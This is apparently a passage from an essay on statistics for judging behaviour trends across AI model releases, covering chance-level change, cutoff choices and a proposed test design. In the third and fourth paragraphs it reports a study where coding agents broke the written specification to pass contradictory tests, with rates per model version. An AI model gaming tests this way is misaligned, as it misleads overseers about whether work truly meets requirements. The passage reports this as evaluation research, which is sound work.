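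A tester can also estimate how large the biggest change would be by chance alone. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, for conversations in which models gave emotional support. A language model scored nine qualities on a ten-point scale across 22 steps between releases, which gave 198 changes. The largest decline was 2.44 points, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, in holding back unwanted advice. Huang and colleagues then simulated 5,000 sets of 198 changes with no real difference behind them. The largest change in a typical set was 1.7 points, and only 13 sets contained one of 2.44 or more (p = 0.0026). The simulation was deliberately cautious, because it assumed that every score varied as much as the score for holding back unwanted advice.

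That decline was in GPT-5's default behavior. The model had become quicker to offer advice, but it could follow an instruction not to. When Huang and colleagues told it to listen and not advise unless asked, its score rose 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level.

In their study, the same score also seemed to fall by 0.63 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 when the comparison used only four conversations that both models had been given. With 30 such conversations, it rose by 0.30.

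The choice of dates can reverse a trend. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 versions from six families the same 20 programming tasks, each under three conditions. In every task, one of the automatic tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules. Over the whole period, the odds of rule-breaking fell by 71% a year. Ozer and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of the versions within each family, treating the version rather than the attempt as the unit, and got a 95% interval of 28% to 93%.

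Among the 28 versions released before July 2026, however, the odds of breaking the rules almost tripled each year. The average rate of rule-breaking was 73%, 77% and 74% in three successive half-years, then dropped to 45%. The most abrupt change was in Claude, where Sonnet 5 broke the rules in 80% of its attempts and the next version, Opus 5, in 2%. Ozer and colleagues chose the July cutoff after seeing the data and say the pattern needs to be confirmed on later releases. Still, anyone who had done the same study in June would have reported that newer versions broke the rules more. The end of 2024 is an equally arbitrary cutoff, and in a series of three or four releases, one such jump can determine the trend.

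### A test that could answer the question

A convincing test would need about 30 releases, with five successive models from each of six families, all in the same tier. Pairing every model with every other in its family would give 10 pairs per family and 60 in total. If scores were unrelated to release order, the later model would score lower in about 30 pairs, with a standard deviation of 5. Finding 19 or fewer such pairs would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, even if no family improved at every step.

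Whether 30 releases are enough depends on how steady the improvement is. Suppose the expected score rises by two points with each release, and actual scores scatter around that trend by about four points. By a rough calculation, the test would detect the trend about 80% of the time. Using 2,500 prompts instead of 541 would hardly help, since it would reduce the total scatter only from 4.4 points to 4.1.

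The extra prompts help in judging the change from one release to the next. If about 13% of prompts change their outcome between two releases, a paired test needs roughly 2,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change. Testing each release on a separate set would need about 6,300 prompts per set. The 2,500 should cover many kinds of instruction, such as 100 types with 25 prompts each, so that one habit can't dominate the result. They should also be new to every model, and programs should check the answers.

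The testers would run every model on every prompt at least three times, on different days, with the same software and the same limits on reasoning. Before seeing any scores, they would publish which model they count as each model's successor, what main analysis they plan to run and how they would correct for multiple comparisons. They would also record each model's price and, where known, its size.

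No one can carry out the full version for 2022 to 2024, because no tier had five releases and many of the commercial models are no longer available. A smaller version is possible with models that anyone can download: four Llama releases at 70 billion parameters, four Qwen releases at 72 billion and three Mistral releases at 7 billion. Within families, these 11 models form 15 pairs and have 3,456 possible orders, of which 42 contain at most two wrong pairs. Two wrong pairs would give a two-sided p-value of 0.024, and three would give 0.078. The result would not cover GPT, Claude or Gemini.
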